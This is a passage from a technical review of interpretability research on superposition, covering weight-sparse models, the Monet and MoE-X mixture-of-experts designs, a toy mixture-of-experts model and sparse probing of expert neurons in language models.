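This does not look like superposition, because most of the predicates belong to one broader category. If the neuron had unrelated meanings, some of its weights might concern digits while others concerned import statements. Comparing the predicates of all the weights that enter a neuron could therefore help find superposition, although the scores need careful interpretation. Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim mark a score as unreliable when removing the weight changes the loss by less than 0.00001.

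Their example from Drori's sparse model is less tidy. One neuron receives its strongest positive inputs on verbs of speech, such as "whispered" and "announced". It has 86 nonzero input weights, but 66 have effects too small to measure in the sample of text. Of the other 20, six respond to speech verbs and raise the neuron's input, three respond to verbs such as "thought" and "believed" and lower it, and one lowers it on "would" and "could". Seven more respond to punctuation, and the last three to more specific patterns.

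The weights that lower the neuron's input may correct for overlap elsewhere. If the channels that carry "whispered" also respond to "thought", the neuron needs a negative weight to cancel the false signal. Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim similarly suggest that speech verbs would otherwise share part of their representation with these neighbouring verbs. But "whispered" and "thought" can both introduce what someone says or thinks. The channels may represent this shared property as one feature, and the negative weight may simply pick out speech.

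### Single-purpose weights in a shared neuron

A weight can have one clear purpose even if the neuron it feeds has several. In the pair code, each of the 15 features writes to two of six neurons, so every neuron has five meanings, but each write weight carries only one feature. Removing the weight from feature (1,2) to neuron 1 changes the readouts only when feature (1,2) is on. A predicate that detected this feature would therefore get a perfect score, as would the corresponding predicate for each of the other 29 write weights. A model could thus pass the single-weight test completely while its neurons still represented features in superposition.

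A weight that passes may itself have more than one meaning. The most common predicates check whether the current token is on a list, such as "th", "ode" and "b". The language model is told to cover the places where the weight matters, not to find an elegant rule. A list with "import" and "7" would pass if the weight mattered at both tokens, and it would still pass on new text. A test for a single meaning would also have to check whether the tokens on each list have anything in common.

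### The weights without an explanation

The robust test leaves 85 per cent of the Python model's nonzero weights and about 90 per cent of the sparse story model's unexplained. Some of these weights have little effect. The effects of single weights range over four orders of magnitude in all four models, and those below about 10⁻⁶ can't be distinguished from numerical noise. Dense models also have many weak connections. *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model* reports that, among the virtual weights from the token "IN" to the output, the median effectiveness is one ten-thousandth of the largest.

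But small effects can't explain most of the failures among important weights. In the two sparse models, only about a quarter of the weights that change the loss by at least 0.0001 pass the robust test.

A weight can also appear unimportant because its effects cancel. In the tiny dense model, a single weight typically improved predictions on some tokens and worsened them on others. If the same happens in sparse models, a weight may change many predictions while ΔCE stays close to zero. Since both formulas divide by ΔCE, the scores would then be erratic.

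Other weights may have a single meaning that the predicates cannot express. In the circuit that closes strings, one weight makes the model less likely to predict a closing quotation mark while a string is still open. The language model's best predicate for this weight scored −0.98 when it could use only the current token. A negative score means, for instance, that restoring the weight where the predicate was true left a higher loss than removing it everywhere. When the predicate could look back up to eight tokens, the score rose to 0.83, although the weight's role had not changed.

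Eight tokens may still be too few. The best node in the string-closing circuit is positive throughout a double-quoted string, however long the string is, and the bracket counter averages over all the preceding text. Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim found no predicates that tracked something like an open string across a prompt. Predicates about tokens also can't easily capture meanings such as "this phrase refers to a person". Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim therefore regard their rates as a lower limit on what the method could find.

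The method also rejects weights that matter everywhere, because it only allows predicates that are true at no more than half of all positions. A weight that acts like a constant could therefore fail even though its explanation, "always", is very simple. Some of the unexplained weights may connect to the almost always active nodes that Drori suspected of acting like constants.

For the Python model, unfamiliar text may lower the rate further. Its training data is not public, so Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim used other Python code. Lin and colleagues found that the comments, names and strings in ordinary Python datasets contain words absent from the model's training data, which made its strongest activations hard to interpret. They got clearer results after simplifying the code.

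Superposition probably accounts for some of the remaining weights, but the rates cannot show how many. For example, one weight feeds into a neuron that detects single quotation marks. The weight's best predicate, which looks for list items in single quotes, has a recovery of 0.34 and an inverse of 0.65, so it misses about two thirds of the weight's effect. If the rest comes from other uses of single quotes, the predicate is too narrow and the weight may still have one meaning. If it comes from something unrelated, the weight is polysemantic. The method doesn't distinguish these cases because it keeps only the best predicate for each weight. Fitting a second predicate only to the positions that the first one misses could distinguish them.

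## How do Monet and MoE-X try to give each expert one meaning?

Weight-sparse training restricts each neuron's connections. Monet and MoE-X instead restrict which parts of an MLP contribute to the output on each token. Monet has 262,144 experts per layer, enough in principle for each to cover one narrow subject. MoE-X has eight experts per layer and is designed to give each neuron inside them one meaning.

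### Earlier designs with many small experts

With only a few experts per layer, each has to handle many unrelated subjects. *Multilinear Mixture of Experts* (2024) reports that, at least in image classifiers, experts come closer to having a single meaning as their number rises. It measures this by switching off one expert and recording how much accuracy the model loses on each class of image. If that expert had a single meaning, the model would lose all its accuracy on one class and none on the rest.

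The obstacle is memory. PEER, another design from 2024, reduces each expert to one neuron with its input and output weights. Park, Ahn and colleagues (2025) calculate in *Monet* that a million such experts in a layer of width 2,048 would still need 4.3 billion parameters. A model with 1.3 billion active parameters would need another 103 billion just for its experts.

PEER finds its experts quickly by placing them on a grid. Each row and column has a key, a learned direction that the router compares with the token's vector to get a score. An expert's score is the sum of its row's score and its column's score. With a million experts, the router computes about 2,000 scores instead of a million, and then chooses only from the experts where the highest-scoring rows and columns cross.

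### 262,144 experts from 1,024 parts

Monet keeps the grid but stores only one part for each row and one for each column. In the version that Park and colleagues call horizontal decomposition, the expert in row i and column j is

Eᵢⱼ(x) = Vⱼ σ(Uᵢx + bᵢ) + cⱼ

The row supplies Uᵢ and bᵢ, which map the residual stream to m neurons, and the column supplies Vⱼ and cⱼ, which map the result back. The function σ is a squared ReLU.

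In the other version, vertical decomposition, half of an expert's neurons come from the row and half from the column. Leaving out the biases, the two halves of its output are

first half = Aᵢ σ(Pᵢx) + Bᵢ σ(Qⱼx)

second half = Cⱼ σ(Pᵢx) + Dⱼ σ(Qⱼx)

Pᵢ and Qⱼ each map the whole stream to m/2 neurons. The row's matrices Aᵢ and Bᵢ write to one half of the channels, and the column's matrices Cⱼ and Dⱼ write to the other half.

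All of Monet's models have 512 rows and 512 columns, which makes 512² = 262,144 experts per layer. In the 1.4-billion-parameter model, each expert has 16 neurons and the stream has 2,048 channels. Each part then has 16 × 2,048 = 32,768 weights, so the 512 + 512 = 1,024 parts have about 34 million in total. If every expert had its own weights, the layer would need about 17 billion. In general, N experts with m neurons each need about 2√N·m·d parameters instead of 2N·m·d, where d is the width of the stream.

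According to a LessWrong post explaining the paper, also titled *Monet*, the parts together make up an MLP of the usual size. The 512 rows have 16 neurons each, or 8,192 in total, which is four times the width of the residual stream. Monet therefore has no more neurons than a dense model but combines them differently.

The router has several heads, eight in the 1.4-billion-parameter model. Each head h gives weights pₕᵢ to a few rows and qₕⱼ to a few columns, and an expert's weight is the product of the two:

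y = Σₕ Σᵢ Σⱼ pₕᵢ qₕⱼ Eᵢⱼ(x)

Suppose one head gives rows 1 and 2 weights of 0.6 and 0.4, and columns 1 and 2 weights of 0.7 and 0.3. Expert (1,1) then gets 0.42 and expert (2,2) gets 0.12. But experts (1,2) and (2,1) also get 0.18 and 0.28, even if they are irrelevant to the token. According to the LessWrong exposition, the extra heads help because one head can select (1,1) and another (2,2). With eight heads, a layer can select at most eight arbitrary experts without also selecting unwanted ones.

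Park and colleagues add two terms to the training loss. One encourages the router to use all rows and columns about equally, and the other encourages each head to put most of its weight on a single row and a single column. At the setting they chose, the top row or column received only about half of a head's weight on average, so the layer usually combines the outputs of more than one expert.

According to the exposition, the design needs at least as much computation as an ordinary MLP, even though the formula lets the layer run all the row parts once and mix their results instead of running 262,144 experts separately.

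### Capability compared with dense models

Park and colleagues trained Monet models of three sizes, and dense models with the LLaMA architecture, on the same 100 billion tokens of educational web text. The table shows average accuracy (%) on eight multiple-choice benchmarks, with no worked examples in the prompt.

| Parameters (dense / Monet) | Dense | Monet, horizontal | Monet, vertical |
|---|---|---|---|
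| 770 million / 850 million | 46.3 | 44.6 | 45.3 |
| 1.3 billion / 1.4 billion | 48.4 | 46.3 | 47.8 |
| 3.8 billion / 4.1 billion | 52.0 | 50.3 | 51.1 |

Monet's vertical version comes within about a point of the dense model, but neither version matches it at any size, even though the Monet models are slightly larger. With five worked examples in the prompt, the largest vertical model is 1.7 points behind and the largest horizontal model is 3.2 points behind. Because of these small differences, a fair comparison of superposition would need a slightly smaller dense model.

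### What the experts respond to

The first evidence for single-meaning experts comes from lists of the tokens that get the highest routing weights. Expert 73,329 in one group of layers responds to the names of US states, including abbreviations such as "Va." and the "Iowa" in "R-Iowa". Expert 54,136 responds to "Bay" in "Bayesian" and "Bayes Theorem", while expert 48,936 responds to "Bay" in "Bay Area". Park and colleagues take the last two as a sign that experts respond to meaning rather than spelling.

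Some of the examples don't fit their labels well. In seven of the ten published examples for the expert labelled "Bay Areas", the token is "Water", mostly in names such as "San Diego County Water Authority". Perhaps it responds to regional bodies. The expert labelled "Chemical Compounds" responds to the sulphur dioxide in a list of pollutants, but also to "Formula F2" and to the hormones T3 and T4, so it may detect letters followed by numbers. Each expert could still have a single meaning that differs from its label.

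Park and colleagues also asked a version of the model to describe its own experts. For an expert that responds to "cartilage", it produced descriptions such as a thin protective membrane. They acknowledge that they demonstrate this method only with examples. The exposition criticizes the paper more broadly for not measuring how many experts have a clear single meaning, so readers can't tell whether the published ones are typical.

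The routing weights also don't show what an expert does once the router has selected it. To save parameters, four consecutive layers share each set of routing decisions, so "Expert 73,329" is four experts with different weights, one in each layer. Because all four share the same routing weights, those weights cannot show whether every one of them does something with US states.

### Removing a subject

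Park and colleagues also switched experts off and measured what the model could no longer do. They sorted the questions in MMLU, a multiple-choice test of academic and professional knowledge, into 14 subjects. They called an expert a specialist if its routing probability for one subject was at least twice that for any other. About 32 per cent of the experts in the 1.4-billion-parameter model were specialists, and the rest counted as generalists.

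Removing the experts that specialise in a subject lowered accuracy on that subject by 2.7 percentage points on average and on the other subjects by about 0.2. Accuracy fell the most in chemistry, by 5.5 points, and by only 0.8 in law. These drops are small partly because the 1.4-billion-parameter Monet models score only 34 to 35 per cent on MMLU, where guessing would score 25.

Removing Monet's experts had more selective effects than switching off individual MLP neurons in the dense model, which Park and colleagues also tested. Switching off the dense model's history neurons lowered its biology score by 8.0 points, while switching off its biology neurons lowered it by 5.1. Removing Monet's history experts lowered its biology score by 0.5 points.

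However, they removed about 6 per cent of the dense model's neurons for each subject, compared with 2.2 per cent of Monet's experts. They also compared Monet with an SAE on the model Gemma 2, where every removal lowered scores on many subjects. That comparison is weak evidence about features, because inserting the SAE had reduced the model's average benchmark score from 57.1 to 47.3 per cent before they removed anything.

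### Programming languages and toxic text

The results for programming languages are stronger. Park and colleagues trained another model on code, removed the experts for one language at a time, and counted the problems it could solve in at least one of 100 attempts. Removing the Python experts lowered the Python score by 30.6 points. For the other five languages, removing a language's experts lowered its score by between 9.1 points (JavaScript) and 26.6 points (PHP). The average loss in the remaining languages was never more than 1.8 points. A commenter on the LessWrong exposition who had tried similar removals found these results very strong and the MMLU results moderately promising.

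The number of specialists does not predict the size of the drop. Across the six groups of layers, JavaScript has about 175,000 specialists and Python has about 57,000. Many of the JavaScript specialists may be redundant, or the model may also rely on generalists to write JavaScript.

With its Python experts removed, the model answered one Python exercise with a shell script that starts a web server. It answered another with a C-style main function, but that function called "print" on a string in single quotes, as Python code might. The experts clearly affect which language the model writes, but these examples don't show whether removing them erased all the information about Python from the model.

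Toxic text was harder to isolate. Park and colleagues ranked experts by how closely their routing weights tracked the toxicity of the text, then removed the highest-ranked ones. Before removal, 93 per cent of a set of provocative prompts led to at least one toxic completion in 25 attempts. Removing 4.1 per cent of the experts reduced this to 77 per cent without affecting the average benchmark score. Removing 14.4 per cent reduced it to 56 per cent and lowered benchmark scores by about one point. If only a few experts were responsible for toxic text, removing far fewer should have been enough to prevent it.

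These experiments test whether experts are selective for a subject, which is much coarser than a feature. An expert that responded to both enzymes and bird names would be polysemantic, but it would count as a biology specialist, and removing it would harm only biology. Generalists may have one meaning that occurs in every subject, such as "the second item in a list", or many unrelated meanings. Chaudhari and colleagues similarly observe that work on Monet and MoE-X often focuses on editing capabilities rather than explaining how the models arrange their features.

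### What removal leaves behind

Switching off a Monet expert leaves its row part and column part in the model, where other experts use them. According to a comment on the exposition, one of Monet's authors explained that they write out the weights of all the row-column pairs and set the unwanted pairs to zero. Readers of the exposition also discussed the difficulty that changing the weight of expert (i,j) through its row or column changes the other experts that share that row or column.

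*GRIP* (2026) describes a similar problem in ordinary MoE models. Training a model to forget something can make the router avoid the experts that store it while their weights stay intact. *Towards Architectural-Level Safety Control* (2026) instead adds eight new experts to every MoE layer, moves hazardous knowledge into them, and then deletes them, weights included. This is straightforward because the new experts share no parts with the others.

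### Can an expert have one meaning if its parts have many?

Park and colleagues tested experts rather than parts, so whether each part has one meaning can only be inferred from the architecture. Each row part and each column part belongs to 512 experts. The 1.4-billion-parameter model has 262,144 experts and 8,192 MLP neurons per layer, so if every expert had its own meaning, there would be 32 meanings per neuron.

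One possibility is that the meanings combine. In a made-up example, a row might stand for chemistry and a column for abbreviations, and the expert where they meet would handle chemical abbreviations. Other experts in the row would handle chemical equations, chemists' names and so on. Each row and column would then have one broad meaning, and these 1,024 broad meanings would produce 262,144 narrow ones without superposition.

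A part's experts may instead have nothing in common. Row 1 might serve US states when paired with column 1 and Bayesian statistics when paired with column 2. Each expert could still have one meaning, because the combination of row and column identifies it. In the pair code, two neurons together identify a feature in the same way, even though each neuron serves several features. The unwanted experts (1,2) and (2,1) in the routing example correspond to the false readings that the pair code gives when two features are on at once.

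The shared parts also limit how distinct the experts' outputs can be. In the horizontal version, all 512 experts in a column write through the same matrix Vⱼ, so apart from a shared bias, their outputs lie in a space of only 16 dimensions. If each expert wrote in one fixed direction, the lower bound on interference from Shi and colleagues would give an average squared overlap of at least 0.06 between these directions, or a typical overlap of about 0.25. The overlap could reflect what the experts' meanings share, but if those meanings were unrelated, later layers would receive false signals for some experts whenever another was active.

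Monet's loss term for balancing the router may encourage unrelated meanings to share parts. The LessWrong exposition argues that experts cannot each have a single meaning and also receive equal numbers of tokens, because some features are much more common than others. Monet balances its rows and columns rather than its individual experts, so an expert can be used rarely if others in its row and column are used often. An easy way to balance a row is to put rare and common subjects in it together, whether or not they are related.

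One could find out which possibility is right by collecting all the text that selects a given row, regardless of column, and checking whether that row's 512 experts have anything in common. Showing that superposition had moved into the parts would also require a comparison with the neurons of an equally capable dense model. A chess experiment in the MoE-X paper comes close to this comparison.

### How MoE-X makes neurons sparser

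Yang, Venhoff and colleagues (2025), in *Mixture of Experts Made Intrinsically Interpretable*, start from the idea that an MLP is easier to interpret if it has many neurons but few are active at once. They first trained small transformers on chess games written as text. The neurons in wider MLPs corresponded better to the positions of the pieces. Sparser activations usually helped too, but the sparsest were not always the best.

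An MoE layer already resembles a wide, sparse MLP. If z₁ to z₈ are the neuron activations in eight experts and w₁ to w₈ their routing weights, the layer's output is the same as that of a single MLP with the activations

z = (w₁z₁, w₂z₂, …, w₈z₈)

In the main chess experiment, each of the eight experts has 2,048 neurons, and two experts run per token. The equivalent MLP therefore has 16,384 neurons, of which 12,288 are zero because their experts are inactive.

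To make the other 4,096 sparser as well, MoE-X uses ReLU inside each expert, because the usual GELU leaves almost every neuron slightly active. It also replaces the router with a formula that chooses the experts likely to have the fewest active neurons.

Running every expert to count its active neurons would defeat the purpose of a router, so Yang and colleagues estimate the count. For each channel i of the residual stream, they take the mean μᵢ and variance sᵢ² of the weights through which an expert's neurons read that channel. If these weights follow a normal distribution, the input to a neuron has mean μ = Σ μᵢxᵢ and variance s² = Σ sᵢ²xᵢ². An expert with D neurons should then have about

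D · Φ(μ/s)

active neurons, where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable is less than z. The expert's routing score is 1 − 2Φ(μ/s), so fewer expected active neurons give a higher score.

For example, suppose three experts have μ/s values of −1, 0 and 1. If each has 2,048 neurons, they should have about 325, 1,024 and 1,723 active neurons, and their scores are 0.68, 0 and −0.68. If two experts run, the router picks the first two, and a softmax gives them weights of about 0.66 and 0.34.

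This router computes its scores from the experts' input weights, so it has no weights of its own. Training can therefore raise an expert's score by making its activations sparser. In a chess model with ReLU experts, this router reduced the average number of active neurons from about 313 to 166.

Having few active neurons does not guarantee single meanings, as the pair code shows. An expert may also have few active neurons because it computes nothing useful for the token, and this router would then favour it.

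### The chess test

Chess allows an objective test because the position of every piece is known. Yang and colleagues defined 768 properties, one for each of the 12 kinds of piece on each of the 64 squares, and checked how well single neurons in the sixth layer detected them.

Their first measure, coverage, finds the best neuron and activation threshold for each property and averages the resulting F1 scores. An F1 score combines precision (how often the property holds when the neuron is active) with recall (how often the neuron is active when the property holds). The second measure, reconstruction, predicts the whole board using only neurons that have a precision of at least 95 per cent for some property, and scores the prediction with F1. All the models use about the same number of parameters per token.

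| Model | Loss | Coverage | Reconstruction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dense, GELU | 0.213 | 0.356 | 0.608 |
| Dense, ReLU | 0.215 | 0.312 | 0.581 |
| Dense, SoLU | 0.216 | 0.306 | 0.343 |
| PEER | 0.214 | 0.323 | 0.426 |
| Monet, horizontal | 0.210 | 0.312 | 0.528 |
| Monet, vertical | 0.212 | 0.283 | 0.482 |
| Switch (ordinary MoE) | 0.212 | 0.424 | 0.734 |
| MoE-X | 0.211 | 0.428 | 0.840 |

The losses are close, which makes this a fairer comparison than most. MoE-X has the best scores, but its coverage is almost the same as the ordinary MoE model's. Its advantage is in reconstruction, and most of that comes from the ReLU, since ReLU experts with the ordinary router already reached 0.829.

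Part of the improvement over the dense model may also come from extra training. Yang and colleagues started MoE-X from the weights of a trained dense model, because each expert otherwise sees only a quarter of the tokens. When they trained MoE-X from scratch, its reconstruction score was 0.657, slightly below the 0.674 of a dense model trained for longer, though its coverage was still slightly higher (0.398 compared with 0.377).

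Width is another possible explanation. MoE-X has four times as many neurons in total as the dense model in the table, so it has more candidates for the best neuron. In the preliminary study, a dense model with 8,192 neurons had a coverage of 0.53, higher than any model in the table. The two experiments may have used different training settings, but the result makes it hard to attribute MoE-X's coverage to its experts rather than its width.

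Both versions of Monet scored below the dense GELU model on both measures. Yang and colleagues suggest that this is because the routing weights of Monet's experts depend on one another through the grid. They scored hidden neurons scaled by routing weights, whereas Park and colleagues judged experts by the routing weights alone. If Monet's experts have single meanings but the neurons in their shared parts are harder to interpret than a dense model's, that would be consistent with superposition having been moved rather than removed.

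This is only weak evidence. Nobody has shown that the Monet models in the chess test had single-meaning experts. The paper describes initializing MoE-X from dense weights but doesn't describe doing so for Monet, so Monet's neurons may have had less training. A low score could also come from features that are orthogonal but not aligned with neurons.

Both measures can also miss superposition in MoE-X. Coverage needs at most 768 good neurons, fewer than 5 per cent of the 16,384, and does not reflect what the others do or any second meaning that appears below the chosen threshold. Reconstruction is stricter because a neuron must be precise, but only above a threshold. Neither measure counts features outside the list of 768, such as a threatened queen.

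### The language test

Yang and colleagues also trained MoE-X on web text in two sizes and reported perplexity, which is e raised to the power of the cross-entropy loss, so lower is better. On a standard set of web pages, the small MoE-X model scored 19.42, compared with 22.83 for a dense GPT-2 model and 18.36 for an ordinary MoE model. At the medium size, MoE-X did best, scoring 14.78, compared with 17.19 for the dense model and 15.43 for the ordinary MoE model. But the dense models were smaller. The small one has 124 million parameters, while the small MoE-X model uses 180 million on each token and has more than that in total.

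In the interpretability test for MoE-X, a language model read 20 passages that activated a neuron and wrote a short explanation. Another copy of the model then predicted, from the explanation alone, which of 200 new passages would activate the neuron. Half of these passages activated it, with ten from each tenth of the neuron's range of activations. The test therefore includes weak activations, which were the main thing the evaluation of Softmax Linear Units missed. On 1,000 randomly chosen neurons, the small MoE-X model roughly matched an SAE trained on GPT-2, and the medium model did better.

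This is stronger evidence than a few selected examples, but it has the same weaknesses as the predicates for single weights. A neuron can pass if its explanation lists two unrelated meanings, and a neuron with one subtle meaning can fail.

The published explanations also show that MoE-X does not give each expert one meaning. In expert 2 of the small model, one neuron responds to times of day, another to hyphenated words and a third to repeated punctuation. Yang and colleagues plotted the input weights of the neurons in their chess model and saw clear clusters for only four of its eight experts.

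Javat and Kazakov (2026), in *A Persistent State for Auditable Mixture-of-Experts Routing*, cite Monet and MoE-X as attempts to make the structure of experts easier to interpret, but do not retest either. Their own design records how earlier layers influence the router and does not require experts to have meanings.

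## Do more experts mean less superposition inside each expert?

Monet and MoE-X don't isolate the effect of having more experts, because Monet's experts share parts and MoE-X has its own router and activation function. Chaudhari and colleagues varied the number of experts in a toy model, and a later study compared ordinary language models with and without experts.

Using more experts might reduce superposition inside each one for two reasons. First, a feature stored in one expert overlaps only with the other features there. Second, a router can make features more common inside an expert than in the text as a whole. If an expert receives mostly LaTeX (a markup language for mathematics), "inside a subscript" is a rare feature overall but a frequent one for that expert. Elhage and colleagues found that neurons in small networks shift from one meaning to several as features become rarer, so more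 frequent features should make single-meaning neurons more likely. This second argument depends on the router sending related text to the same expert, and Lasy and colleagues argue that training favours mixing unrelated topics.

### A toy mixture of experts

The toy model extends the one from 2022 and uses the same kind of input x. Each expert e has its own matrix Wᵉ, which compresses the input to m numbers, and its own bias bᵉ. It reconstructs the input as

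x̂ᵉ = ReLU((Wᵉ)ᵀWᵉx + bᵉ)

A router picks k experts in the usual way, and the model outputs a weighted sum of their reconstructions, with weights that add up to one.

Chaudhari and colleagues measure how much room a feature gets within an expert:

Dᵢᵉ = ‖Wᵢᵉ‖² / Σⱼ (Ŵᵢᵉ · Wⱼᵉ)²

This is the feature dimensionality of the earlier toy model, except that the sum covers only one expert's matrix. Two features represented as opposite directions in one dimension of an expert each have a dimensionality of 1/2. If each feature instead has its own dimension in a separate expert, both values rise to 1.

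A second measure gives the average number of features per dimension:

(1/k) Σₑ pₑ ‖Wᵉ‖² / m

‖Wᵉ‖² is the sum of the squared entries of the expert's matrix. A fully represented feature contributes about 1 to this sum, so the sum is roughly the number of features in the expert. pₑ reflects how much the model uses that expert. If the full expression is above 1, an average expert stores more features than it has dimensions.

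In the main comparison, a dense model stores 100 equally important features in 20 dimensions, and three mixtures each divide the same total of 20 dimensions among their experts. The last column gives the total number of parameters, including the router and biases, based on the paper's description of the set-up.

| Model | Dimensions per expert | Active experts | Active dimensions | All parameters |
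|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dense | – | – | 20 | 2,100 |
| 4 experts | 5 | 1 | 5 | 2,800 |
| 10 experts | 2 | 2 | 4 | 4,000 |
| 20 experts | 1 | 5 | 5 | 6,000 |

The dense model stored more features than it had dimensions, and the number of features per dimension fell as the number of experts rose. The mixtures tended to store about one feature per dimension. Chaudhari and colleagues describe the four models as having equal total parameters, but only the compressing matrices are equal in total size. With 20 experts, the router and the biases add twice as many parameters as those matrices contain.

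### The cost in reconstruction

The dense model reconstructed its inputs better than all three mixtures at every level of sparsity, with a loss about 0.03 to 0.08 lower. Chaudhari and colleagues attribute this to its greater superposition. They suggest in their abstract that mixtures may be more interpretable "without sacrificing performance", which does not fit their main comparison. The gap narrowed as the number of experts grew, but adding experts also increased the mixtures' advantage in router weights and biases.

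The comparison also isn't made at equal loss, which a claim that superposition was removed requires, and the mixtures appear to have stored fewer features. In a smaller example with 20 features of unequal importance, a dense model with six dimensions represented 10 features (1.7 per dimension), while three experts with two dimensions each together represented 8 (1.3 per dimension). The paper calls these numbers comparable, but the difference between them is the entire reduction in superposition.

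The claim about performance is easier to defend if we compare models by the parameters they use on each input. The mixtures above use only four or five dimensions at a time, while the dense model uses 20. In other experiments, every model had the same number of active dimensions, and the average loss fell as the researchers added experts. But adding experts also gave those mixtures more dimensions in total, which would reduce the need for superposition in any design.

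### Does the formula lower the score by itself?

The three mixtures run k = 1, 2 and 5 experts per input, and the formula for features per dimension divides by k. Whether this lowers the result depends on pₑ, which the paper defines in two ways that disagree when more than one expert runs. If pₑ is the probability that expert e runs, the values add up to k across experts, so dividing by k gives an ordinary average. If pₑ is the expert's average weight in the output, the values already add up to one, so dividing by k makes the result k times smaller.

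Suppose 20 experts each store one feature at full length in their single dimension, and five run at a time, with each expert used equally often. Each expert runs with probability 0.25, and the first definition gives the correct score of 1. Each expert's average weight is 0.05, so the second definition gives 0.2.

Larger matrix entries could cancel this reduction. If only one of the five active experts stores a feature, and each expert has a weight of 0.2, that expert must output five times the feature's value. The squared length of the feature's direction must then be about 5, which brings the second version of the score back to 1. Chaudhari and colleagues don't report these lengths for the three mixtures, so the further fall from 4 experts to 10 and 20 is hard to interpret. The two definitions agree when only one expert is active, so this problem doesn't affect the difference between the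 dense model and the four-expert mixture.

The measure also does not count the information in the choice of expert. If the router picks a certain expert only when feature 7 is on, that expert can output 0.5 for feature 7 through its bias, without storing the feature in its matrix. Some of the representation of features could therefore move from the experts to the router without affecting the score.

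### A router with clean inputs

The toy model's router receives the 100 features directly and has a separate weight for each pair of feature and expert. A language model's router receives the residual stream, where features may already overlap, so it can confuse one feature with another. The toy model therefore shows how experts behave when the router can distinguish every feature.

Chaudhari and colleagues also describe an ideal case in which no expert needs superposition. Suppose that at most m features are on at once, and that every possible set of m features has its own expert with m dimensions. Each expert can then give each of its features its own dimension, and the model loses nothing. But with 100 features and five on at a time, this takes about 75 million experts. The router in the proof also has to identify exactly which features are on, which a linear router may not be able to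 do.

With realistic numbers of experts, much of the overlap remained. Chaudhari and colleagues trained 100 mixtures, each with 10 experts of 10 dimensions, on 100 features. Of the 1,000 experts, 461 stored no feature without overlap, 387 stored one, and only 14 stored more than two. When the researchers set the router's initial weights so that each expert began with its own group of features, 335 experts still stored no feature without overlap. An expert generally stored only the most important of its initial features without overlap, and when all features were equally important, every feature stayed in superposition.

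### Gradual changes instead of sharp ones

As a feature becomes rarer or more important, the best dense toy model may abruptly switch from leaving it out to giving it its own dimension, or start storing it in superposition. These jumps are called phase changes. To see whether mixtures of experts have them too, Chaudhari and colleagues trained models with two or three features, one or two dimensions per expert, and one active expert. They varied the features' rarity and the last feature's importance, and kept the best of ten training runs for each combination.

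The dense models had clear boundaries between the strategies. In the mixtures, the changes were mostly gradual, and at least one expert usually stored the last feature with less overlap than the dense model did. But each extra expert also added dimensions. Two experts with one dimension each have room for two features, while the dense model has to fit both into one dimension, so an abrupt choice between them is less necessary in the mixture. Chaudhari and colleagues also found training less stable with more experts, which could make a sharp boundary look gradual.

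The paper calls its mixtures more monosemantic only in the sense that their features overlap less. Rotating the compressed numbers within an expert changes neither WᵀW nor the output, so low overlap implies a neuron with one feature only when the expert has a single dimension.

### Looking for a concept in a single neuron

Herbst, Wermter and Lee (2026), in *The Expert Strikes Back*, tested neurons in language models with k-sparse probing, a method that Gurnee, Nanda and colleagues (2023) introduced in *Finding Neurons in a Haystack*. A probe is a simple classifier that predicts from a model's activations whether a concept is present. A k-sparse probe may use only k neurons. To choose them, Herbst and colleagues compute for each neuron j

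aⱼ = |average activation with the concept − average activation without it|

and keep the k neurons with the largest values. They then fit a logistic regression to those neurons alone. If one neuron predicts the concept nearly as well as 64 do, the concept is concentrated in that neuron. If the probe needs many neurons, the model may have spread the concept over them.

They tested 58 concepts, including parts of speech, LaTeX elements such as subscripts, code elements such as loops, and simple properties such as capital letters. The dense models were two versions of OLMo, Llama 3.2 3B, Qwen3 4B, Ministral 3 3B and Pythia 12B. The table lists the six mixture-of-experts models.

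| Model | Experts per layer | Active per token | Share active | Neurons per expert |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mixtral-8x7B | 8 | 2 | 0.25 | 14,336 |
| OLMoE-1B-7B | 64 | 8 | 0.13 | 1,024 |
| gpt-oss-20b | 32 | 4 | 0.13 | 2,880 |
| ERNIE-4.5-21B-A3B | 66 | 6 | 0.09 | 1,536 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 128 | 8 | 0.06 | 768 |
| GLM-4.7-Flash | 65 | 4 | 0.06 | 1,536 |

For each concept, the group collected 5,000 tokens, half with the concept and half without. They trained probes using 1 to 64 neurons in every layer of the dense models and in every expert of the mixtures. Each expert's probes used only the tokens that the router sent to that expert. For each concept, they reported the F1 score of the best layer or expert.

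Probes on experts did better than probes on dense models in nearly every comparison, and the gap was widest when the probe used one neuron. Experts often came close to their best score with that single neuron, while dense models usually needed more. The advantage appeared in all four groups of concepts and was larger in models that activate a smaller share of their experts. Mixtral, which activates a quarter of its experts, scored below sparser models such as Qwen3-30B-A3B but above its dense counterparts.

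Herbst and colleagues tested whether the mixtures did better simply because they have more total parameters. They compared OLMoE, which has about 7 billion parameters and uses about 1 billion per token, with the dense OLMo-7B. OLMoE still did better, and they conclude that sparse routing matters more than size.

### How the test favours experts

Models with equal parameter counts can have different numbers of neurons. OLMoE has about 1.05 million MLP neurons, three times as many as OLMo-7B, because each of its neurons has fewer weights. Some of its advantage could therefore come from extra width rather than routing, as with MoE-X. The study also matches models by active parameters rather than loss.

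Choosing the best expert gives the mixtures more chances to score well. OLMoE has 1,024 experts across its 16 layers, so its score for a concept is the best of 1,024 results, compared with the best of 32 for OLMo-7B. The paper describes a training set and a test set but no third set for choosing between experts, so lucky test scores may have influenced the choice. Luck matters more in small samples, and an OLMoE expert receives an eighth of all tokens on average, which leaves about 156 of the 5,000 for its test.

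The router's selection of tokens may be a bigger problem. The 5,000 tokens are balanced, but those that reach a given expert may not be. Suppose an expert receives 300 of them and 270 contain the concept. A probe that always answered "yes" would get an F1 score of 0.95 (precision 0.9, recall 1) without using the neuron. On the balanced sample, it would get 0.67. Herbst and colleagues acknowledge that the router has already acted as a coarse filter, but they do not describe rebalancing the tokens afterwards. If they did not rebalance them, some high scores may reflect the router's selection rather than what any neuron detects.

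Each of these advantages probably grows as routing becomes sparser, because sparser models tend to have more experts, each seeing a smaller and narrower set of tokens. The six mixtures also differ in training data and expert size, so the trend cannot be attributed to the share of active experts alone. A stricter test would divide a dense model's neurons into expert-sized groups, give each group the tokens that a real expert had received, and pick the best group in the same way. If the gap between the dense model and the mixtures then disappeared, it would have come from the method.

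### A good probe does not establish a single meaning

Even a perfect comparison of this kind would not answer the main question, because a probe shows only that a neuron distinguishes one concept from a chosen set of counterexamples, not what else activates the neuron.

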